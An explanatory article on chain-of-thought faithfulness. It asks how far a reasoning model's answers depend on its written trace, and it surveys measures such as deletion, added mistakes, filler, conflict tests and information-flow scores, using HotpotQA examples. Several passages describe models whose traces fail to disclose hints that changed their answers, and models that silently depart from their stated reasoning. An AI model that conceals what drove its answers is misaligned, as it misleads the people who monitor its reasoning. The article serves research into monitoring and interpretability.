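# Why extra context can make a model more accurate while its answers depend less on its stated reasoning

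## Reasoning traces, answer steps and what it means for one to depend on the other

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. People who use such models, or who monitor them for bad behaviour, often read the steps as the explanation of the answer. But the model usually has other material too, such as a set of documents, which can shape the answer largely independently of the steps.

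*HotpotQA* (2018), by Yang, Qi and colleagues, is a collection of about 113,000 questions that mostly need facts from more than one document. One question asks for the previous band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the rock band's album *Apple* came out. Two short Wikipedia passages together give the answer. According to the passage on Mother Love Bone, its frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the planned release of *Apple*. According to the other, on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, Wood was also Malfunkshun's lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun.

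A model given this question might first write: "The member who died just before *Apple* was Andrew Wood. Wood was earlier the lead singer of Malfunkshun. So the band is Malfunkshun." That text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the answer step, the model then produces its final answer, "Malfunkshun", from whatever text is available to it at that point. The context is all the input other than the trace, namely the question, any instructions and the passages.

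Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they produce a trace the same way they produce any other text, one token at a time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the practice of writing traces goes back to prompts such as "Let's think step by step", which got ordinary chat models to write out their working. Developers trained later models, like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to do this without being asked. The survey finds no obvious structural difference between these models and the earlier chat models, so the trace has no special status within the model. It is part of the same sequence as the question and the passages, and nothing forces the answer step to use it.

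A model normally goes straight from its trace to its answer, so it has the same context for both steps. But a system can also store the trace and send it back in a new request with passages added, removed or changed, so that the answer step sees different context. The experiments in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) rely on this separation, which makes it possible to hold the trace fixed and test how passages affect the answer step alone.

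In practice the passages usually come from retrieval-augmented generation, a method that *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A search component fetches text that looks relevant to the question, and the system adds it to the model's input so that the model can use facts it didn't learn in training. Search is imperfect, and HotpotQA imitates that. In one version of the test, the model gets ten passages in shuffled order. Two are gold evidence, the passages that the question's human author worked from. In the Malfunkshun case, those two passages contain eight sentences, and the author marked five of them as establishing the answer. The other eight passages are distractors, which a search program picked because their wording resembled the question's.

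### Two paths to one answer

The passages and the trace reach the answer through the same mechanism. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers. To work out what comes next, the model takes a weighted average over the vectors of the tokens so far. A token's share of this average is its attention weight. A function called the softmax makes the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest. To use invented figures, one such average just before the model writes "Malfunkshun" might put 0.5 on the trace, 0.3 on the passages and 0.2 on the question and instructions. A real model computes many of these averages for every token, each with its own weights, and none of them reserves a share for the trace.

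The passages can therefore affect the answer in two ways. They can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or they can affect the answer directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the first as arrows from prompt to trace to answer, and the second as arrows from prompt straight to answer. The second is the direct route, meaning the context's influence on the answer that does not pass through the reasoning trace.

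A little notation makes this exact. Write *c* for the context, *t* for the trace and *a* for the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, start from the fact that a model generates the trace given the context, and then the answer given both:

p(t, a | c) = p(t | c) · p(a | c, t)

Because the last factor is conditioned on *c*, the context can affect the answer directly as well as through the trace. If the trace already contained everything in the context that bears on the answer, p(a | c, t) would equal p(a | t). Wang and colleagues define a faithful chain of thought by this equality.

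The direct route can be easy, as the Malfunkshun question shows. A competent model will very likely still get the answer if the trace is deleted and the two passages remain. It might combine the passages internally without writing anything down, or it might need only one of them. The sentence about Wood in the *Return to Olympus* passage also mentions his later membership of Mother Love Bone and his death, so a model that merely matched those words to the question could answer "Malfunkshun" without using the other passage. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) points to the same weakness in another HotpotQA question, about a satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first step is to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, but this is unnecessary because the passages contain only one person best known for a satirical novel. The MuSiQue dataset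 filters out questions with such shortcuts, which is why later studies often use it beside HotpotQA.

The two paths are harder to separate than the arrows suggest. When the model writes "Andrew Wood" in its trace, it computes a vector at that position while attending to the passages, so the vector can hold information that the two words do not, such as "Malfunkshun". The answer step then attends to the vector. Wang and colleagues count this information as having passed through the trace, although a person who reads only the words would not find it. Claiming that the trace's internal states carry the answer is therefore different from claiming that its text does, and someone who wants to use the trace as an explanation needs the text to carry the answer.

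The direct route can be harmful or helpful. Jia and colleagues give the worrying case, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer while the trace stays nearly the same and contains no sign of the hint. But the model would also be using the direct route if its trace for the Malfunkshun question went wrong halfway and the passages still led it to the right answer, which most users would welcome.

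### Three properties under one name

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several different things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from this. Three of them matter here.

Trace dependence is how far the final answer would change if someone removed or altered the reasoning trace. It is a causal property, so measuring it requires cutting the trace, or changing its last line to a different band, and running the answer step again. High dependence is not always a good sign. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) presents a method that makes answers follow the written rationale more closely. Its stated limitations are that this stronger tie does not establish that the rationale reflects the model's internal reasoning, and that it can do harm when the rationale is wrong.

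Groundedness is whether the supplied passages support the statements in the trace or the answer. It can be checked by comparing the texts, without rerunning the model. Retrieval researchers often call this faithfulness too. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues complain that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning process. They distinguish both from plausibility, which is only whether the text looks coherent. In retrieval research, *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) warns that supporting citations and a factually correct answer may not ensure that the reasoning is faithful to the retrieved text.

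Disclosure is whether the trace mentions the information that changed the answer. The usual test plants a hint in the prompt, keeps the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks the trace for it. Disclosure rates vary a lot with the type of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested a range of reasoning models, traces acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 79.4% of those labelled "unethical". Rates also depend on what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared a text search for any reference to the hint with a language model that judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across the study's classifiers, and the gap reached 43.4 points for hints that encourage the model to agree with someone. For example, if a trace opens with a professor's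 suggestion and then works the problem out independently, the text search counts it as a mention, but the language model may well not.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested something close to disclosure, using documents in place of hints. It prompted Llama-3.1-70B, on 200 questions, to pick the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed the documents one at a time to check the answer. The model was right on only 26% of the questions. Because the test queried the model directly instead of searching its trace, it shows what the model could report when prompted, which may differ from what it would write unprompted.

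A response can have one of the three properties without the others. Suppose the user adds to the Malfunkshun question that a friend thinks the band was Malfunkshun. The model writes a trace stating that Andrew Wood died days before *Apple* was due and that *Return to Olympus* came out after his death. The passages support both statements, but neither statement names the earlier band. The model then answers "Malfunkshun". Suppose it does so because of the friend's opinion, so that removing the remark changes the answer but removing the trace does not. The trace and the answer are both grounded, but there is no trace dependence, and there is no disclosure because the trace doesn't mention the remark.

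Now suppose the friend wrongly suggests Pearl Jam, a band that appears in the *Return to Olympus* passage only because one of its members put the album together. The model writes that Wood had sung with Pearl Jam, doesn't mention the friend, and answers "Pearl Jam". If someone edits the line about Wood, the answer changes. This is trace dependence without groundedness or disclosure. A third model might write that it will go with the friend's suggestion, add the same false claim about Wood, and still answer "Pearl Jam" when the trace is removed. That trace discloses the cause of the answer, but it isn't grounded and the answer doesn't depend on it.

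Real measurements show the same kind of split. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares two results about traces in different languages. On maths problems in eleven languages, damaging the trace affected the answer more outside English, which suggests stronger dependence. In separate work, nearly all traces left out the adversarial hints they were tested with. The paper argues that these results need not conflict, because an answer can depend on a trace that doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many traces that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments, drawing more traces for the same question made the hint turn up more often, at least when it came from a professor, but made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks on the page.

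### The puzzle

A model can answer from a reasoning trace alone, or from the same trace with passages added at the answer step. The puzzle is that adding the passages raises accuracy but lowers trace dependence, so the stated reasoning becomes a worse account of why the model gave its answer.

It is plausible both that extra context makes a model more accurate and that it makes the model's answers depend less on its stated reasoning. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that supplying context nearly doubled the share of chemistry questions that models got right, with or without a reasoning stage, but it did not measure whether the answers depended on a reasoning trace. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a model that answers questions about images has to draw its answer from a written rationale. This guarantees that the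 answer depends on the rationale, but any visual detail the rationale leaves out is lost.

Extra context can make a model more accurate while its answers depend less on its reasoning trace, but whether and how often the two occur together is an empirical question. In results from Li and colleagues on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, one model shows both effects and another shows only the second. The models had written their traces with all ten passages in view. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 37.6% exactly right when it answered from its trace alone and 50.9% when the ten passages were restored at the answer step. The same change reduced the benefit of having the trace from about 23 percentage points to about 4. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller model of the same family, the benefit fell even more, from about 37 points to 6.5, but accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 48.0%.

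Part of that drop is almost inevitable. With neither trace nor passages, these models answered only 13% to 15% of the questions correctly, so almost any relevant text would have helped them a lot. With the passages, the model can score above 40% without a trace, which leaves less room for the trace to improve accuracy. The answer step may still copy its answer from the trace's last line on questions where the passages would have led it to the same answer, so a smaller gain in accuracy does not prove that it has stopped using the trace.

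## How dependence on the reasoning trace is measured

In most tests of trace dependence, an experimenter changes the trace, has the model answer again and compares the answers. Checking that the original trace and answer agree is not enough, because even if both end in "Malfunkshun", the model may have taken the answer straight from the passages. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes this point about models that first write a structured intermediate result, from which a fixed rule computes the decision. A decision that fits the result may still come from a shortcut in the input, so the stricter of the paper's two scores requires the decision to fit the original result and, after an edit, the edited one.

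### Truncation, mistakes and filler

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several tests that researchers still use. The team drew 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. The team changed only the trace, not the context, so the results can't show the effect of extra evidence.

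In the early answering test, researchers prompted the model for an answer with none of the trace, then again with one more sentence of it each time. They plotted how often these answers matched the one the model gave with the full trace. The score is the area above this curve. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer at every cut. If the model reaches its final answer only after the third sentence of a four-sentence trace, the score is roughly 0.6. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy school science questions 0.02.

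A high score shows that the model had not settled on its answer before it wrote the trace, but not which part of the trace mattered. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so an answer step that merely copied the last line could also score high. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model with both passages in its context will probably answer "Malfunkshun" wherever the trace is cut, whether or not it used the trace when it was available.

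For the adding-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error. The original model continued the trace from that point and then answered. In one question, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and because 6% was not one of the options, it chose 4.67%. The algebra problems scored 0.52 on this test, and the easy science questions scored 0.07.

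When an inserted error carries through to the answer, the model can hardly be ignoring its trace, but it has also written new reasoning after the error, so the test doesn't isolate the answer step. A low score is even harder to interpret, as *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study inserted errors into three-digit additions by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and let the model continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations and classed 66.6% as open corrections, where the model remarked on the error and fixed it. The final answer then stays the same, which the mistake test counts as a sign that the model ignores its trace. A model that reads its trace closely enough to catch errors would therefore get a low score.

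Kang and colleagues also found that editing a trace can change the dependence the edit is meant to measure. A trace for 111 + 435 includes the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Over 256 such problems, the model followed the edited number 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to process the edited traces using attention weights recorded from runs with intact ones, it followed the edited number 73.3% of the time. Using weights recorded from runs with edited traces gave only 14.7%, so the forcing alone doesn't explain the increase. The model apparently detects the error and shifts its attention elsewhere, so it may depend on an untouched trace more than the editing test suggests.

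Repetition within a trace can also hide the answer's dependence on it. These traces state the sum twice at the end. When Kang and colleagues altered only the last statement, the model always gave the original sum, but when they altered both, it gave the altered sum 99.2% of the time. An experimenter who made only the first edit would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the trace. This result comes from one arithmetic task with standardised traces, but the same mistake could occur with any trace that states its conclusion more than once.

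Filler replaces the whole trace with dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to check whether traces help only because extra tokens give the model more room to compute. The dots did not raise accuracy above the level without a trace, which counts against that idea. Wang and colleagues use filler to score dependence instead. For each of *M* questions (500 in their experiments), they compare the original answer ŷᵢ with the answer after replacement, ŷᵢ(filler), and take the share that changed:

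FT = (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(filler) ≠ ŷᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. A high score shows that the content of the trace contributes something that a row of dots doesn't. It doesn't show which sentence matters, and part of the score may come from the model reacting to strange input. In the original experiments, accuracy on some tasks fell slightly as the rows of dots grew longer.

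### Deletion and conflict

The trace deletion test removes the whole trace. Lanham and colleagues used it in place of the truncation and added-mistake tests because it takes less compute and ranked their tasks in much the same order. They used it to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. A plausible reason is that the larger model can answer more of the questions without a trace. If so, a deletion score reflects what the model could do without the trace as much as what it does with it. Passages at the answer step should also lower the score, because they help a model answer without its trace.

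Experimenters can count how many answers change or measure how much accuracy falls, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, deleting the trace turns 20 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 5 points, although at least 35 answers have changed. The accuracy measure, which Li and colleagues call trace contribution, can hide a good deal of dependence because it is a net effect. Lanham and colleagues' logic questions show a similar pattern. The trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet these questions had the second-highest early answering score, 0.26.

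The measurement also depends on what replaces the trace. Li and colleagues used a short placeholder, and in one set-up this led Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, to answer 15.1% of the MuSiQue questions with more than 120 characters. All of these long answers were marked wrong. Part of the trace's apparent benefit therefore came from keeping answers short.

A high deletion score shows that the answer would often be different, or worse, without the trace. It doesn't show what the model does when the trace and the passages disagree. For that, Li and colleagues built a conflict test:

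1. They replaced the correct answer throughout the gold evidence with a false one of the same type. For the Malfunkshun question, this could mean writing "Soundgarden" wherever the passages have "Malfunkshun".
2. They kept a pair of versions only if a separate model could recover the intended answer from each. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
3. The tested model wrote a trace from each version. They dropped any pair in which a trace didn't clearly state its own version's answer.
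4. They swapped the traces, so that the answer step had the Soundgarden trace with the Malfunkshun passages, and the reverse. They then counted the answers that followed the evidence, the trace or neither.

They also ran the unswapped combinations, to check that the model answers correctly when its sources agree.

If answers mostly follow the trace, its conclusion can override contrary evidence in the passages. This is stronger evidence of the trace's influence than a deletion score, but only for cases where the trace and the passages conflict. In ordinary use they usually point to the same answer, and the conflict test can't show which of them produced it. Li and colleagues found that more answers followed the trace when it stated the original answer than when it stated the false one. The model's knowledge from training may explain the difference, or the edited passages may still have contained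 clues to the original answer. They also found that two ways of setting up the answer step can lose similar accuracy under deletion but follow the trace at very different rates in the conflict test, so neither test can replace the other.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

All of these tests require editing text and running the model again. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task without a specially designed edit or hint. They analyze how information flows between the prompt P, the trace C (not the context) and the answer A. In their account, a faithful trace has three properties.

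Sufficiency means that the trace is enough to predict the answer, so H(A | C), the entropy of the answer A given the trace C, is low. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p(a), it equals −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) bits, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. Jia and colleagues calculate H(A | C) with a separate reference model, q, to test whether an outside reader could work out the answer from the trace.

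A trace is complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt would further reduce uncertainty about the answer. Wang and colleagues express the same condition as p(a | c, t) = p(a | t).

Necessity means that changing C changes A. No amount of reading transcripts can establish this, because it takes an intervention on the trace.

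A trace that names Malfunkshun is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the model would have answered from the passages anyway. A trace that only identifies Andrew Wood, leaving the answer step to find his band in the passages, could be necessary but is incomplete. A complete trace can still fail to disclose what influenced it. When the answer follows from the false claim about Wood and Pearl Jam, the friend's remark behind that claim may have no further effect on the answer, even though the trace never mentions the remark. Completeness also doesn't distinguish helpful uses of the direct route from harmful ones.

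To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block some of the model's attention. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, which gives p(A | C). Another stops them from attending to the trace, which gives p(A | P). They compare each result with the normal distribution, p(A | P, C), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

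KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

where D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / r(a)]. DE stands for direct effect. A high KL-DE suggests a strong direct route, and a high KL-Nec suggests that the trace is necessary.

Take the trace that stops at Andrew Wood, and suppose that only Malfunkshun and Pearl Jam are in play. These probabilities are invented:

| What the answer step can attend to | Malfunkshun | Pearl Jam |
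|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trace | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trace only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prompt only | 0.8 | 0.2 |

KL-DE = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33 bits

KL-Nec = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 bits

Removing the prompt changes the answer much more than removing the trace does, so the direct route from prompt to answer has the larger effect. If the reference model also gave the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after reading the trace, the entropy would be 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for two answers, and the trace would be far from sufficient to determine the answer.

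Even with the mask, the trace's vectors can carry information from the prompt to the answer that the trace's words don't express. A low KL-DE therefore doesn't guarantee that a human reader could find the basis of the answer in the text. The reference-model entropy is the better check of whether a reader could.

The gradient measures need no masks. A gradient gives the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Here, for each token t, g_t is the size of the gradient of the model's loss on its answer (a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable) with respect to that token's vector. Jia and colleagues add these up and take shares:

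Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum over prompt, trace and answer)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum over prompt, trace and answer)

If the sums were 6 for the prompt, 3 for the trace and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE would be 0.6 and Grad-Nec 0.3. Both scores measure the effect of very small changes to the vectors, which may differ from the effect of deleting a sentence. The scores also depend on length. Ten extra passages add hundreds of terms to the prompt's sum, so Grad-DE could rise even if no single passage had much influence.

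### Checking the measures against acknowledged hints

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with hints added to the prompts. They kept only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and had four language models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures, which don't use those judgements, also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec separated the two models clearly but wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

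This is modest support, because with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of getting the order right. The comparison also relies on whether traces disclose the hints, which can differ from whether answers depend on the traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that hints can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention them. Some of the DeepSeek traces that don't mention the hint may be of this kind, in which case KL-Nec could be less wrong than it looks. Jia and colleagues, however, attribute its apparent error to a bias in the measure and advise against relying on it alone. KL-Nec is in effect a deletion test scored on probabilities, so ordinary deletion scores deserve some of the same caution.

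A variant of KL-Nec takes all its probabilities from the reference model, so it works for models whose weights are secret. But it measures whether the reference model, rather than the tested model, needs the trace. If the reference model can solve the question from the prompt alone, the score will be low no matter how much the tested model relied on its reasoning.

### When the answer is nearly certain

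KL measures are least reliable when the model is almost sure of its answer. Jia and colleagues saw this in a model they trained to repair code. KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer instead of simply tracking the use of shortcuts, and it rose over some ranges of entropy and fell over others. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly with entropy.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives Malfunkshun a probability of 0.99 with nothing masked. If masking the prompt lowers that probability to 0.01, KL-DE is about 6.5 bits. If masking lowers it to 0.001 instead, KL-DE is about 9.8 bits. The model switches to Pearl Jam with near certainty in both cases, but the second score is about 50% higher because the logarithm magnifies differences between tiny probabilities.

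The opposite happens when the prompt alone is nearly enough to determine the answer. Without passages, the model might give "Malfunkshun" a probability of 0.9 with the trace and 0.5 without it, for a KL-Nec of about 0.53 bits. With passages, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, and KL-Nec falls to about 0.005 bits. The trace has become less necessary, because the model would almost certainly give the same answer without it. But, like a smaller gain in accuracy, the lower score doesn't prove that the answer step has stopped using the trace.

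Relevant passages tend to make a model more certain, so comparing KL scores with and without passages mixes changes in how the model reaches its answer with changes in its confidence. Confidence affects gradient shares less. With two possible answers, every g_t contains the same factor, one minus the probability of the chosen answer, which cancels when each g_t is divided by the total. Still, Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests, and they did not try them with varying amounts of evidence.

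### Comparing the measures with one another

Testing a measure properly requires traces known to be faithful or unfaithful, and Lanham and colleagues had none. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built some by changing what a model treats as fact. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of the model receives the false information that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava count how often a measure does this, with a tie counting as half, so random scoring would average 0.5.

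Zaman and Srivastava tried this on fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-hop reasoning. Filler did best overall, but the performance of the measures varied with the task and the model. One weakness of early answering is that cutting a trace short can leave it incomplete or nonsensical, and the model may be reacting to that. Measures that recorded how far the answer's probability fell generally did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. If replacing either of two explanations with dots leaves the answer at "No", a yes-or-no measure scores them the same, but the probabilities may still differ. The probability-based measures were also more sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

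The comparison works only if the model takes in the false fact. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often left out the fact that was supposed to matter. They did not evaluate the conflict test or Jia and colleagues' gradient measures.

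## Why passages at the answer step add accuracy and open a route around the trace

A reasoning trace is a lossy summary of the context. The three-sentence trace for the Malfunkshun question gives Andrew Wood's name and his earlier band, but leaves out most of what the two passages contain. This does no harm when the trace is right. When the trace is wrong or stops too early, the answer may need the omitted facts, and the model can still find them if it has the passages at the answer step.

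Imagine an ideal answerer, one that draws every valid conclusion from whatever it sees. Passages can't lower its accuracy, because it could always ignore them and answer from the trace alone. Write *y* for the correct answer. With only the trace *t*, the best the answerer can do is pick the most probable *y*. The same trace could have come from several contexts *c*, so that probability is an average over them:

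max_y p(y | t) = max_y Σ_c p(c | t) · p(y | c, t) ≤ Σ_c p(c | t) · max_y p(y | c, t)

An answerer that sees only the trace has to give the same answer for every context that could have produced it, while one that also sees the passages can choose a different answer for each context. If the same unfinished trace turned up with ten sets of passages, six supporting one answer and four another, the answerer could get at most six right from the trace alone, but all ten with the passages.

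The model wrote the trace from the context, so an ideal answerer that has the context and whatever the model knew from training would learn nothing more about *y* from the trace. Given the passages, this answerer would have the highest possible accuracy and no trace dependence, since deleting the trace would not change its answer.

Real models still need their traces because they can't draw every conclusion at once. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In standard information theory, the coded messages already contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, and decoding adds none. But for a reader with limited computing power, decoding creates usable information. A trace does something similar when it states "Wood was earlier the lead singer of Malfunkshun" in one sentence that the answer step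 can use directly. So we should expect passages to reduce trace dependence in a real model without removing it.

Real models can also do worse with passages than without. The proof assumed that the answerer could ignore them, a requirement that *Conditional probing* (2021) calls "optional ignorance". It applies to a set of possible predictors, which must include one whose output doesn't depend on the extra input. A deployed model is a single predictor with fixed weights, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore a distractor. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on HotpotQA when the passages came back, so they must have made more right answers wrong than they corrected wrong ones. A model can also rely too much on its trace. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 models repeated a wrong answer planted in the trace despite having the full evidence.

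### An example with 100 questions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and its trace reaches the right answer on 70. An answer step that receives only the trace always repeats the trace's answer, so it scores 70. If the answer step also receives passages, it corrects 18 of the trace's 30 wrong answers and repeats the other 12, but the passages mislead it on 4 of the 70 questions the trace got right.

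| Trace's answer | Final answer matches the trace | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70) | 66, all right | 4, all wrong |
| Wrong (30) | 12, all wrong | 18, all right |
| Total (100) | 78 | 22 |

The score is now 66 + 18 = 84, and the answer agrees with the trace in 78 cases. Suppose that deleting the trace would leave 45 of those 78 answers unchanged, because the passages lead the model to the same answer. Then the trace decided only 33 of them, or 42% of the matches. Someone who only compared traces with answers might conclude that the stated reasoning explains 78% of all the answers.

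Suppose that without passages, 15 of the 100 answers would stay the same if the trace were deleted, because the model remembers them from training. The other 85 depend on the trace. In this example, adding passages raises accuracy from 70% to 84% and cuts the number of answers that depend on the trace from 85 to 33.

In 22 of the 52 cases that make up the drop, the answer departed from the trace, and these departures account for the whole change in accuracy. In the other 30, the passages made the trace redundant. This redundancy is hard to avoid, because passages good enough to correct a wrong trace will often be good enough for the model to answer correctly without a trace.

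As with any deletion score, "decided" means only that the answer needed the trace. The model may still have copied the 45 surviving answers from the trace. The trace may also have contributed to some of the 22 departures, for example by identifying Wood correctly before naming the wrong band.

The example also shows when passages would stop helping. If *r* is the share of traces that are right, *k* the share of wrong ones that the passages correct, and *m* the share of right ones on which they mislead, accuracy changes by

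(1 − r) · k − r · m

Here the gain is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.057 ≈ 0.14. If *k* and *m* stayed the same, the gain would fall to zero when about 91% of traces were right, and at 95% the passages would lower the score to about 92.6. A model that writes better traces may also be harder to mislead, so the real threshold could be higher.

### Facts the trace left out

Right answers after wrong traces also turn up in real output. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) checked 50 of Llama3.1-8B's trace and answer pairs by hand from each of six datasets. A right answer followed a wrong trace in 17 pairs from ProntoQA and 7 from ProofWriter, two sets of logic puzzles that supply facts and rules. The other four datasets, on maths and common sense, had at most one such pair each. Luck explains some of these cases. ProntoQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would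 have given the right answer after about half of its 23 wrong traces. On ProofWriter, a wrong trace usually led to a wrong answer, in 29 of 36 cases.

In one puzzle, the trace omitted the fact "Gary is quiet" and the rule "All round, quiet things are not blue", but the model still answered correctly. To find out how, Li, Cao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of steps instead of taking a single one. When the trace was wrong but the answer was right, the trace drew less information from the puzzle and contributed less to the answer than correct traces did. The statements missing from the trace ranked among the top contributors to the answer more often than in an average case.

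This attribution evidence fits the direct route well, but a firmer test would be to delete "Gary is quiet" from the puzzle at the answer step, leave the trace unchanged, and see whether the answer changes.

The team also tried to move the recovered facts into the trace. Their method, QUIRE, has the model answer once, picks the three statements that contributed most to that answer, and adds them as hints before the model writes new traces. It then takes a vote that gives more weight to traces that draw more on the question. For Llama3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.0% on ProofWriter and from 86.8% to 95.0% on ProntoQA. Simple voting over several traces reached 60.6% and 93.2%, so it accounts for much of the ProntoQA gain. The traces also came closer to the reference solutions. The trace may therefore be able to provide some of the accuracy that comes from the direct route. But the model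 still had the whole puzzle when it answered, and similarity to a reference solution doesn't show that the answers depended more on the new traces.

A model that departs from its trace may say that it is doing so. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered numbers in traces for maths word problems and let the models continue. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number also appeared earlier in the question or trace. It recovered less often from an error in a new calculation, and least often when the false number appeared twice. More evidence for the correct value increased stated corrections more than silent ones.

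That test covered only GPT-4, and when Yee and colleagues made the errors larger, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in most cases made more silent corrections. The models could also write more than a bare answer, whereas an answer step limited to outputting "Malfunkshun" leaves no space to say that the answer departs from the trace.

### Answering from the trace alone

If the answer step doesn't receive the context, the answer can't bypass the trace. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applied a version of this idea to logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to work out what Emily is afraid of from a list of facts about animals. In the selection step, the model gets the facts and the question, and picks "emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". In the inference step, it gets a new prompt containing only those two facts and some worked examples, and writes "emily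 is afraid of mice". The system adds this sentence to the facts and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times, and the last inference is the answer.

The inference step isn't given the question, so it can't jump to an answer and then justify it. The selection step can't invent facts because it can only score those already in the context. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model used this way scored almost twice as high as it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Splitting the work also made each step easier, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of closing the direct route from question to answer.

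Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained separate models for the two steps and added an answering component, the Halter. One of their questions asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. After two rounds, the system infers that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases. The Halter then works in two stages:

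1. It sees the question and the latest inference, and outputs only whether it knows the answer. If not, the system goes through another round, and after a set number of rounds it returns "Unknown".
2. It sees the inference and the answer choices, without the question or the passages, and picks the choice that matches the inference most closely. Here that is "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

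For true-or-false puzzles from ProofWriter, the Halter also needs the statement it has to judge. The dataset contains a negated version of every statement, so the statement alone doesn't reveal the answer.

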